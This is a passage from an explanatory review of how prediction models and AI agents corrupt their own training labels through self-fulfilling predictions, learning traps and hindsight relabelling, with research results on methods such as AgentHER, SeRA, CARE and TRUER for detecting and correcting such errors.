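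A self-fulfilling prediction can do harm while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival and reserves treatment for the patients with the best prospects. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

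Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour. With illustrative numbers, the result might be:

| | Everyone gets treatment | Only patients with slow-growing tumours do |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| How often the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor (ties count half) | 60% | 71% |

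The model's ranking improves because withholding treatment makes its pessimistic predictions come true. If the hospital retrained the model on the new records, those records would appear to confirm that patients with fast-growing tumours have little chance of surviving.

Checking that a model's probabilities are accurate doesn't solve the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In that setting, deploying a model whose probabilities are accurate both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, because either treatment decisions stayed the same or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. They therefore recommend measuring patients' outcomes in a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model.

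### Useful models that look bad

Self-defeating predictions have the opposite problem. If an alert leads doctors to prevent a death, the record contains an alert with no death after it, so a useful model can appear to raise false alarms. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this with a model whose real accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points, measured recall was about 40% below its true value and measured precision was about 65% below.

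Their correction for precision is

true precision = observed precision − (change in outcome rate due to the model ÷ share of cases flagged)

The pump agent's observed precision is zero if it counts every shutdown as a false alarm. Suppose it knows from earlier records that 1% of readings normally come just before a failure. With the alarms in use, that share falls to 0.1%, because failures follow only the 10 signs that the agent misses. The drop is 0.9 points and the agent flags 5.85% of readings, so the formula gives 0.9 ÷ 5.85 ≈ 15%, which is the true precision.

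The agent gets this answer without a randomized trial, but the answer is correct only if nothing else has changed since the agent collected the earlier records. If the pump has aged, the old failure rate is too low and so is the corrected precision. Ansari and colleagues handle such changes by estimating the treatment's effect separately, which requires records of everything that influenced both who was treated and how they fared. They acknowledge that withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would measure performance accurately, but object that it could endanger those patients once doctors rely on the alerts.

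Retraining on such records can damage the model. I.M. Matters (2023) and ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) report a simulation, using data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, of models that predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. After one round of retraining on records that its own use had changed, a model that predicted death lost 9–39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. A death model built after a kidney-injury model had been in use lost 8–15%. When both models were in use together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

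The last two results show that an agent's labels can change because of someone else's model. Scotland's health service has faced a similar risk with SPARRA, a score for predicting emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could see and might act on the third version while researchers were developing the fourth.

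### Learning traps

An agent that avoids whatever looks bad corrects its overestimates more easily than its underestimates. Suppose the pump agent tries 100 repair methods that each work 70% of the time, and drops any that fail on first use. It drops about 30 good methods and never gets another result from them. If it tries 100 methods that each work only 30% of the time, about 30 will succeed at first, but the agent keeps using those and soon finds out that they are poor.

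Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, and they call a stable false belief of this kind a learning trap. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed that a learning trap can form without bad luck. They asked 101 people to collect honey from hives of cartoon bees. Of the 16 varieties of bee, only the four that had both of two particular features, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10 cents.

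Someone who decides to avoid all spotted bees will never get stung, but will miss a third of the friendly ones and never learn that spots alone are harmless. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of feedback. One group learned a bee's type only if they approached it, while the other also learned the types of the bees they avoided. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second group 81.5%. The first group also thought that 36% of the hives were dangerous and the second group 28%, when 25% actually were. The two groups did not differ significantly in average points, partly because a few people with full feedback approached almost everything.

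A computer model of the task helped separate the effect of having little feedback from the effect of the learner's choices determining which feedback it got. The simulated learner kept avoiding some friendly bees when it saw outcomes only for bees it approached, but this bias disappeared when it saw the same number of outcomes for randomly chosen bees. The pump agent's random trial relies on the same principle, since even a few outcomes are useful if they weren't selected based on what the agent already believes.

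Later experiments found the trap repeatedly. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that only about 20% of participants in Rich and Gureckis's main 2018 study learned the correct rule, while about 45% settled on a one-feature rule. FORRT's replication record, *The limits of learning*, lists a successful replication with a somewhat smaller effect.

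Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested how much the order of early examples matters in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention*. With full feedback, 5.3% of people ended up using a one-feature rule, compared with 21.3% when feedback depended on their choices. When feedback depended on their choices and the early examples made a single feature look decisive, the figure rose to 42.7%. The same misleading start produced only 8% with full feedback, so the early mistake persisted mainly when people could avoid the evidence against it.

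A learner in a trap can also miss later changes in the world. In *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) changed the rule partway through the experiment without telling participants. Of 21 people whose one-feature rule made them avoid the bees affected by the change, 19 kept the old rule to the end, and none of the 21 noticed the change.

The pump agent could get stuck in the same way with heavy load. Another 1,000 hours of heavy load without a failure would have corrected its overly broad category, but if the agent shuts the pump down under heavy load, it will never observe those hours.

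### When the loop corrects itself

Acting on a category does not corrupt the labels if the agent sees the same outcomes regardless of what it does. An agent that forecasts tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, for example, gets the true figure whatever it predicted. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found that retraining helped under such conditions. Over six simulated years, a model that was never retrained ranked a patient who needed admission above one who didn't 87.5% of the time, and retraining every six months raised this to 89.3%. The predictions could not change who had been admitted, so retraining adapted the model to changes in the hospital without causing further changes.

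Acting on the category also reveals some errors. If the pump agent misses a warning sign, it leaves the pump running and sees the failure, so it can learn that its category was too narrow. It gets no such evidence when the category is too broad. The reverse is true for a lender. It sees when a loan goes bad, so it can learn that its category of good applicants was too broad, but it never sees whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Retraining can correct the mistakes that lead to an observed outcome, but the others will accumulate unless the agent sometimes acts against its category.

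Other agents can supply some of the missing evidence. Budiono and colleagues let people in a learning trap watch a partner's choices, but not the results. About a third of the 25 people whose partner followed the correct rule learned it, compared with none of the 19 who continued alone. Watching someone with a different wrong rule rarely helped, even though that partner approached friendly bees that the learner was avoiding. Exploration also helps. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned its true structure better.

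The agent may also be able to choose an action that shows whether a flag was correct. If a mechanic can see the fault by opening the pump, the agent can order an inspection at each flag instead of a shutdown. At $200 each, 585 inspections would cost $117,000, compared with $5.85 million for the shutdowns, and would label all 90 real warnings and all 495 false alarms without letting the pump fail. But the mechanic has to record any fault before repairing it, or the agent will again see only a pump that kept running.

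## How well does relabelling work in current language-model agents and robots?

When goals are sentences, such as "find a hotel in Leeds under £90 with parking", hindsight relabelling relies on a model to decide what a failed attempt achieved and write an instruction that fits. This instruction can be false or too loose. Suppose the agent found a hotel at £120 and never checked the parking. "Find a hotel in Leeds with parking" would be a false label, because the agent never established that the hotel had parking, and it would put a failure into the agent's category of success. "Open a travel website" is true, but almost any attempt would satisfy it, so labels like this fill the category with successes that required very little. "Find a hotel in Leeds under £130" is true and keeps most of the original difficulty.

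### How AgentHER relabels a failure

*AgentHER* turns failed attempts by web and tool-using agents into training examples in four stages:

1. **Failure detection.** A program sorts each failure into one of six types, such as "incomplete" or "constraint violation". It discards attempts that contain nothing useful or that involve major errors, such as invented observations.
2. **Outcome extraction.** A second step lists what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in its observations.
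3. **Relabelling.** GPT-4o mini writes a new request that the attempt would satisfy and rates its own confidence. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the request and the attempt and gives a separate rating. Both ratings must reach a threshold, and GPT-4o mini gets up to three tries.
4. **Packaging.** The attempt becomes a training example for the new request. It also goes into a preference pair, which trains the agent to match the attempt to the new request rather than the original one.

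Unlike plain imitation of relabelled attempts, the preference pair keeps some evidence that the attempt failed at its original goal. Without these pairs, one model's success rate fell from 26.5% to 24.0%. The two-model rule has an exception: if no request meets the threshold with both models, the pipeline can keep one that GPT-4o mini alone rated at 80% of the threshold or higher.

Human annotators rejected 5.9% of the labels that GPT-4o mini had accepted alone, and 2.9% of those that Qwen had also accepted. Using Qwen for both roles gave 4.4%, which suggests that models with different training catch more of each other's mistakes. But the 2.9% comes from only four bad labels out of 137, so the true rate could be between about 1% and 7%.

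The annotators judged whether each attempt was a correct and complete demonstration of the new request, but they didn't see the original request, so they could catch false labels but not labels that loosened the original. In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu that was open after 9 pm on Sundays. The agent found none, and the new request asked for the best-rated Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu. Both models accepted the attempt because the new request didn't require a Michelin star.

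The paper's other example appears to contain an error. A user wanted a list of open software issues that had not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for recent updates, got eight, and reported that none were out of date. The other three were presumably the ones the user wanted. The new request was for all open issues, and both models accepted the attempt because all 11 had appeared on the screen, although the agent's final summary covered only eight.

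### What the relabelled failures added

Across four models and two benchmarks, training with the relabelled failures raised task completion rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points compared with training on successes alone. For example, Qwen2.5-7B completed 17.8% of WebArena's web tasks when trained on successes alone and 26.5% when trained with the relabelled failures. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that use online services, its rate rose from 61.2% to 72.6%.

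The models trained on attempts at 612 WebArena tasks and were tested on 200 others, so they could not have memorised the answers. Both sets of tasks used the same websites, but when Qwen2.5-7B trained only on WebArena, adding relabelled failures to the successes also raised its score on ToolBench, from 57.1% to 66.6%.

Some of the gain does not depend on correct labels. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 20.4% on WebArena when the failures were paired with random requests, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. The model may have learned how to operate the websites regardless of the stated goal.

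The paper also repeated the process, using the improved model to collect new failures. The success rate was 17.8% in the first round, which used only successes, and 26.5%, 27.9% and 28.2% in the next three. The share of failures that could be relabelled fell from 71.5% to 66.0%, which the paper attributes to the remaining failures being harder as the agent improved.

That trend matters because these models are old. The first 3,000 WebArena failures came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was chosen because it was weak, and the models that judged them or were trained on them date from 2024. Current agents fail less often at simple tasks, so their failures may contain fewer simple achievements to relabel.

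### Does the noise bound hold?

*AgentHER* argues that a few bad labels are tolerable, using a lower limit on the expected gain:

gain ≥ p × Δ − (1 − p) × ε

Here p is the precision of the accepted labels, Δ is the gain from perfect labels, and ε is the most harm one bad pair can do, on the same scale. With p at 97.1%, the gain is positive unless the harm from a bad pair is more than 33 times the benefit from a good one.

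The paper's experiments allow a rough check of the formula. Without the confidence threshold, 15% of labels were bad, and the gain of Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena fell from 8.7 points to 4.5. Fitting the formula to the results with and without the threshold gives a Δ of about 9.7 points and an ε of about 25, or 2.6 times as large. With these values, the formula predicts success rates of 25.5% when 5.9% of labels are bad and 26.0% when 4.4% are bad. The measured rates were 25.7% and 26.0%.

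The formula seems reasonable for one round of training in which labelling errors have unrelated causes. It assumes that errors are independent and that the harm from each is limited to a fixed amount, and related errors would break both assumptions. The pipeline accepted 2,144 relabelled attempts on WebArena, so with p at 97.1%, about 62 were bad. One label that repeated the mistake with the issue dates would do almost no harm. But if all 62 repeated it, and only 100 of the accepted attempts involved dates, the agent would learn the wrong method as the usual one. It could then fail nearly every request with a date limit while its average success rate still rose. It would also repeat the mistake in the next round's attempts, so p would not stay at 97.1%.

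### Other ways to choose the successes

Three other methods differ in what they count as a success. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hindsight Supervised Learning, *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, and *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) introduces BREW.

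| Method | What becomes a success | What confirms it | Effect on the mix of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHER | A failed attempt with a new request | Two different models | On WebArena, 2,144 relabelled failures join 500 original successes |
| Hindsight Supervised Learning | Every goal achieved during any attempt | One larger model | Adds many easy goals, which weighting partly offsets |
| ECHO | A rewritten route to a goal the agent could have reached | The model that wrote it | Adds successes that never took place |
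| BREW | A new run at a reworded task | A grader that checks the new run | Passing runs rise from half to about two-thirds |

In Hindsight Supervised Learning, a 70-billion-parameter model labels the attempts of a 1-billion-parameter agent. It lists every goal the agent achieved, even during a successful attempt, and marks which actions contributed to each one. Training ignores the other actions. If n of an attempt's T actions were relevant, the method samples it in proportion to

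(n ÷ T)^0.8 × n

An attempt with 10 relevant actions out of 12 gets a weight of 8.6, and one with 4 out of 20 gets 1.1. This weighting favours efficient solutions to longer tasks over goals the agent achieved by accident.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the method raised the success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 78.4% to 97.8%. The gain was only about three points on a shopping test, where each attempt can achieve one goal. When human demonstrations were scarce, relabelling helped only if the method ignored irrelevant actions. With 800 demonstrations, the success rate in familiar rooms was 85.0% with the full method, and 62.9% both without this step and with no relabelling.

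A version that relabelled only the final goal of failed attempts, as older methods do, could reduce performance. With all the human demonstrations available, it scored 70.2% in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 78.4% without relabelling. Li and colleagues point out that a stronger agent produces fewer failures to learn from. That explains why the benefit would shrink, but not why relabelling would lower the score.

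Of 200 labels checked by hand, 180 were correct. One wrong label said "put a cool tomato in fridge", but the agent had only cooled the tomato with the fridge and never put it inside. The labelling model was much better at recognising completed tasks than at completing them, since it finished only 21–34% of the household tasks when it acted as the agent.

The mix of goals was still uneven after relabelling. The human demonstrations had about as many tasks that involve placing one object as placing two, but the relabelled set had twice as many one-object tasks as two-object tasks. Tasks that involve examining an object made up less than 5% of the relabelled set. An agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded on every one-object task but only about 55% of the examining tasks.

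ECHO changes the attempt as well as the goal. In one case, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. ECHO wrote a three-step route to the star and stored it. Since the agent had never picked up the star, the stored success was a prediction based on what the agent had observed. Hu and colleagues tested 40 of these routes by giving them to an agent, which reached the goal 34 times. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps, and in the other four the agent didn't follow its instructions.

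In this simulated grid, ECHO earned 80% more reward on average than an agent without memory. In an office simulation where agents had to ask colleagues for information, it was slightly less accurate than the best alternative, and no single method was best in every organisation. ECHO keeps whichever route to a goal has the shorter description, so a wrong route could stay in memory and block a correct one that takes longer to describe, though Hu and colleagues say this was very rare.

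BREW has the strongest check, because the agent must attempt the reworded task again. BREW then writes notes from the graded attempts for later use. The same behaviour produces a warning if the attempt fails and a recommendation if it passes, so relabelling changes the kind of advice in the notes. Kirtania and colleagues report that about half of the failures became passes, raising the share of passes from 50% to roughly 66%. These figures are not quite consistent, since converting half of the failures would give 75%.

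Relabelling raised BREW's success rate on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, from 56.8% to 61.7%. An agent without notes scored 53.3%. Relabelling added 3.4 points on customer-service tasks and 1.7 on spreadsheets. But the OSWorld notes came from only 20 training tasks and about ten relabelled failures, so a different ten failures might have given a noticeably different result.

### Relabelled actions in robots

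Robots can also learn from relabelled goals. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a task that a robot cannot yet do, relabels the robot's failed attempts with the tasks they did accomplish, and trains on them until progress carries over to the original task.

*Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, November 2026) relabels the robot's actions instead. The robot works alone, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. The person's corrections are scarce, but the robot records a great deal of its own activity. The paper's method, SeRA, runs later versions of the robot's policy on these records to propose what the robot should have done. It accepts a proposal only if at least ten later versions are available and they largely agree.

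The researchers compared two ways of using the accepted proposals in simulation. One trained the robot to copy each proposed action exactly, and the other treated it as the centre of a set of acceptable actions. These are the success rates when all methods trained on the same existing data:

| Task | No autonomous experience | Exact relabelled actions | Sets of acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
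| PushT | 86.5% | 66.4% | 92.0% |
| PickCan | 99.8% | 11.9% | 99.8% |
| Square | 90.8% | 65.0% | 96.3% |
| TwoArmLift | 87.6% | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| ThreePiece | 93.3% | 37.6% | 98.9% |

When the robot collected new data during training, exact copying again did worse than using no autonomous experience on four of the five tasks. Using sets of acceptable actions did better on all five.

The difference fits a confirmation loop. Suppose the robot originally turned its gripper to 10°, a later version proposes 14°, and the best angle is 12°. Copying the proposal exactly trains the robot towards 14°. The next version is then more likely to propose 14° too, so the versions agree more even though the angle is wrong.

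SeRA instead accepts any action a that satisfies

distance(a, new action) ≤ distance(new action, old action)

In the example, this allows anything from 10° to 18°. Training picks its target from the actions within this range that the current policy already favours. If that policy favours 12°, the wrong proposal does not move it away from that angle. Human corrections get much narrower ranges, so they can still guide the robot towards the right angle.

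This protection fails when a later version makes the same mistake as the old one. The distance between their proposed actions is then zero, so the set contains only the mistaken action, which becomes an exact target again. The method assumes that each set contains a best action, and Li, Della Santina and Kober acknowledge that agreement between versions cannot guarantee this.

Sets also fail if the proposals are poor enough. Success on ThreePiece fell from 98.9% to 9.5% without the agreement check. Some of SeRA's advantage came from human corrections that covered only part of a movement, which the basic method discards. Using these corrections without any relabelling gave 97.1% success on the same task.

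In a tomato-picking test on a real robot, with 20 trials per method, SeRA succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for the basic method and 60% for the version that added only the partial corrections. The gap between 80% and 60% is four trials, which could be chance. The researchers did not test exact relabelled actions on the robot.

### Agents that reuse their own successes

An agent can also store its successful attempts and read them as examples before similar tasks. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) found that this raised success from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% on a game about combining elements, and from 75% to 79% on database queries. The environment determined which attempts had succeeded, so these gains do not show how well an agent could judge its own attempts.

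Even with reliable labels, some stored successes led to later failures, because the agent had succeeded despite a bad decision and later repeated that decision. Results also varied between runs of the same procedure, because early examples influenced which later attempts succeeded and entered memory. Sarukkai and colleagues scored each stored attempt by how often the agent succeeded when it used that attempt as an example. Keeping the best-scoring attempt for each task raised success in the element game from 64% to 72%.

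Self-judged successes can help too. Hu and colleagues' implementation of Agent Workflow Memory prompts the model to classify each of its attempts as a success or failure, and stores summaries of those classified as successes. In their office simulation, this reduced the messages needed per question by about 1.6, from a typical total of about eight.

Agents tend to follow stored examples closely, which is dangerous when those examples contain errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a simulated driving agent that stored its own routes with one that stored the correct route each time. The agent that stored its own routes immediately performed worse, because errors in one stored route affected later ones. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) cites a ten-point gain from selectively deleting records instead of letting the memory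 grow unchecked.

*Hippo* (2026) describes a correct answer that led to a bad lesson. A task asked for a user's software projects with more than 100 stars, and the user had none. The model that wrote the lesson was given the correct answer, and it advised the agent to reply "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson on three related tasks that did have matching projects, and it answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each.

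A later version hid the answer from the lesson writer and excluded lucky successes. Its lesson explained how to sort the projects and check their stars, and the agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each task. Because both changes were made at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

A success can also become out of date. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that most systems give an agent its past experience without checking whether the assumptions behind it still hold. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models after changes that made their earlier experience wrong. They succeeded 46% of the time with their own history of the earlier task, but 88% with one written by the researchers that included checking the result. The models copied this check. A study that uses carefully written histories would therefore underestimate how often an agent's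 own memories mislead it.

Storing lessons can be riskier than storing attempts, because a lesson may stay in memory after the conditions that made it true have changed. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule can return after it is deleted. The agent follows the rule and stores the resulting attempt, then derives the same rule from that attempt after the original is deleted. The paper reports associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of the cause.

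Researchers tested agents using three models on three benchmarks, updating the agents' memories ten times. Averaged over the nine combinations, a basic agent without memory succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 54% for an agent with stored attempts and 49% for one with both stored attempts and rules. An agent that stored only its attempts and outcomes, wrote guidance for each task when needed and then discarded it succeeded 60% of the time. Memory therefore helped, but permanent rules removed some of the benefit.

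### What the tests rarely measure

Few of these experiments run long enough to show whether label errors build up. AgentHER's success rate was still rising slowly after three rounds of relabelling, but the paper reports label precision only once. BREW relabels failures once, before it starts refining its notes. SeRA trains for hundreds of rounds, but its training data includes human corrections throughout, so its results are weak evidence about an agent that relabels its experience without human help.

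Chance events are also mostly missing. Sarukkai and colleagues define their tasks so that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is where hindsight relabelling is safest.

ToolBench is less predictable, since a quarter of its failures came from tool errors, often because online services were unreliable. But the rule-based version of AgentHER's failure detector rejects every attempt it classifies as a tool error. Suppose two services provide the same data and one of them crashes three times out of four. The relabelled data would omit the crashes and keep the successful calls, just as the robot's records of the dangerous square omitted its breakdowns.

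Nakayashiki tested the effect of luck directly and found that lessons from a lucky success had almost no effect compared with lessons from an unlucky failure. However, each agent read only one lesson, once, alongside the full log of past runs. An agent that retrieves many lucky successes without such a log might behave differently.

None of these studies reports whether the agent's idea of success has widened. AgentHER comes closest by checking the variety of its new requests, which covered 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the original successes. But a request can belong to a new type and still be easier than the one it replaced.

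Suppose 40% of the 500 original successes on WebArena involved a strict condition, such as a price limit or a date, but only 10% of the 2,144 relabelled attempts did. Adding the relabelled attempts would reduce the share of training examples with a strict condition from 40% to 16%, even if every new label were true. The agent could then complete more tasks on average but be more likely to return a restaurant without the star the user asked for.

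## How can a corrupted category be noticed and corrected?

To find a corrupted category, an agent usually needs evidence that does not come from its own labels. Training error measures how well a model fits its labels, so it falls whether those labels are right or wrong. High confidence and agreement among a model's samples are also weak evidence that the labels are right, because both rise in a confirmation loop.

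In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues prove for a simple case that training can settle on a wrong answer. Each step moves a model's setting θ in the direction that reduces its true error L, but a persistent bias b pushes every step off course:

new θ = θ − η × [∇L(θ) + b]

Here η is the step size and ∇L(θ) is the slope of the error at θ. If the error curve is bowl-shaped and the steps are small enough, θ settles where the slope equals −b. The correct setting is at the bottom of the bowl, where the slope is 0.

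Suppose the pump agent is learning how much hotter warning signs run than healthy readings. The true figure is 10°C, the error is ½(θ − 10)², the step size is 0.5, and mislabelled readings add a bias of −2 to the gradient. Starting from 0, the agent's estimates are 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25, and they settle at 12. Each change is half as large as the last, as it would be without the bias. An engineer who watched the estimates settle would therefore notice nothing wrong.

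### Training that looks healthy

The proof shows only that a stable error is possible, so the researchers also looked for one in real networks. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, then changed the labels on about half the automobile images. Each new label was the wrong class that the classifier ranked highest for that image.

Training error rose briefly and then fell. Average final accuracy on automobiles ranged from 23% to 50% depending on how long this phase lasted, although longer phases were not always worse and individual runs varied widely. The rule was harsher than ordinary self-training because it was designed to replace correct predictions with wrong labels.

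The amount of relabelling is a poor measure of the harm. In a gentler loop, the researchers took the 7.5% of images with the least certain predictions after each pass through the data and relabelled them with the classifier's best guess. After 50 passes this had affected 70% of the training images, but accuracy on automobiles was still about 92%, presumably because most of the guesses were right.

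The more worrying pattern appeared in a language model that the researchers first trained on school mathematics questions involving percentages, ratios or fractions, with answers that were 25% too high. The model's own answers then helped determine whether each question kept its wrong solution or got the correct one back. Training error fell from 0.246 to 0.022, but accuracy on these questions also fell, from 67% to 13%. Accuracy on other questions stayed above 70%.

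One kind of error can be detected without true labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models to separately judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models each accept both, they share an error.

Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The check finds those six errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and look like correct ones. After the researchers removed the models' tendency to say yes, the check found 30–78% of shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the test. Training a model to be consistent would make this check less useful, because the model's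 remaining errors would rarely involve a contradiction.

### Evidence aimed at the error

Zhang and colleagues also tested what it takes to correct a settled mistake, using a simulated discovery system that chose its own experiments and made 332 observations. Region A of its search space was broad and easy to find, with an average value of 0.67, while region B was narrow and remote, with an average of 0.73. The system wrongly preferred A in all 19 runs they analysed, but they had selected those runs from 20 partly because the runs ended with this mistake. The result therefore doesn't measure how often such systems go wrong or how reliably a check would catch their mistakes.

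The researchers then added a few true observations to each run and retrained the model.

| Observations added | Runs corrected by random observations | Runs corrected by observations near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

In a matched simulation where A really was better, none of these additions changed the correct ranking. The observations near B corrected the comparison between the two regions but did not make the model more accurate overall.

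A second test used a classifier that had learned to associate a small corner marker with automobiles. Adding the marker to other images changed 33.5% of its predictions. Retraining with 50 extra examples reduced this share to about 10%. About half of those examples were images of other things with the marker added and their correct labels. Retraining with the same 50 images without the marker reduced the share only to about 25%.

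In both tests the researchers had to specify the error in advance. They knew which regions to compare, and they had added the marker themselves. An engineer who suspects that the pump agent has confused heavy load with a fault can inspect 50 heavy-load readings, and will find few faults or none if the suspicion is right. A random sample of 50 readings would include only one or two under heavy load, too few to test the suspicion. An engineer who doesn't yet suspect a particular error can start with the newest members of a category. If most of them share a feature that older members lacked, that feature is worth testing.

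### Checking answers before they become labels

Some corrections stabilise training without adding outside information. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) took majority-vote labels from a fixed earlier version of a model instead of refreshing them as the model changed. This made training much more stable, with about the same performance. The earlier version's mistakes remain in the labels, but they can't compound from round to round.

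*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a program check to the vote that chooses a training label. A model writes 64 solutions to a question, and a second language model translates each one into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as more than one vote. Counting it as five votes worked best. The answer with the most votes becomes the training label.

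Suppose 30 of the 64 solutions give the same wrong answer and 12 give the right one. If eight of the right solutions pass the check and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 44 votes to 30. But if four of the wrong solutions also pass, the wrong answer wins by 46 to 44.

With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for ordinary majority-vote training. Using the second model as a checker without running code gave 18.3%, so running the programs accounted for about half the gain. The method beat majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three test sets, though some margins were smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain came on logic puzzles, where a solver checked the answers. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy there from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on the checked labels raised it to 78.5%.

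The checker's verdicts on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's solutions were right only 73% of the time, because the solutions were often mistranslated into code. This is why giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding every solution that failed. With a very weak checker, the labels were less stable than those from a simple majority vote. Running code also can't catch a misreading of the question if the translation repeats it.

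### Buying the labels that matter most

Another option is to obtain some true answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that wrong majority labels were causing training to collapse. Label accuracy fell steadily before performance dropped, and excluding the wrong labels from training prevented the collapse.

CARE obtains true labels where they would change the training update most. It trains with GRPO, which scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. CARE measures a label's value by the distance between the scores under the true label and those under the majority label.

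Suppose four of a model's eight answers agree. If those four are right, the two sets of scores are identical and the distance is 0. If the four are wrong and no other answer is right, the distance is 2.8. If the four are wrong but two of the others are right, the distance rises to 5.0, because the majority label discourages the correct answers as well as rewarding a mistake.

CARE can't calculate this distance before it buys the true answer, so it trains two small classifiers to predict it from the model's internal activity, the lengths of its answers and how the votes split. One classifier estimates whether the majority is right, and CARE keeps the most reliable majority labels. The other ranks the remaining questions by their expected distance. CARE buys answers for the top-ranked questions and drops the rest from that round of training.

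The researchers bought answers for 20% of the questions. These are the average scores on six sets of mathematics problems for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels bought at random, majority votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with 20% true labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
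| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying labels for a random 20% of questions barely helped, because the wrong labels on the other 80% still caused training to collapse. Training on the bought labels alone worked better than combining them with majority votes.

Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from discarding doubtful labels. When the researchers used the true distances to choose which answers to buy but kept every other majority label, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.0%, less than CARE scored with predicted distances. The choice of which answers to buy still mattered, since CARE did worse when it bought them at random from the questions it considered unreliable.

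### Training a corrector on separate problems

An agent may lack true answers to the problems it is working on but have them for similar ones. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used those similar problems to train a corrector, a language model that reads a solution and scores it from 0 to 9.

The training emphasised wrong answers that had won the vote and right answers that had lost it. In one experiment, only 153 of 3,648 solutions were right answers that had lost. Each counted about 32 times as much as a right answer that had won, so the corrector could not do well just by approving popular answers.

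The researchers then froze the corrector and used it while another model trained on new problems. The corrector checks the most popular answer first and accepts it if it scores 5 or more. If it rejects that answer, it checks the runner-up. If it rejects both, no answer earns a reward.

TRUER beat majority-vote training in all nine combinations of model, corrector and problem set. On a set of 40 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 55.4% over three runs with majority votes, 60.0% with TRUER and 64.7% with true answers. In a single run with a smaller corrector, the gain was only one percentage point.

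The corrector also makes errors. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on MATH-500 problems, the corrector reduced the number of wrong answers that were rewarded from 27,737 to 2,208 out of 118,400, but increased the number of right answers that went unrewarded from 1,084 to 2,383. This is worthwhile when false rewards are the main problem, as they were here.

The corrector had to be trained for this to work. In one comparison, it accepted 52% of wrong answers before training and 18% afterwards. On one competition, the model did worse with an untrained corrector than with majority voting.

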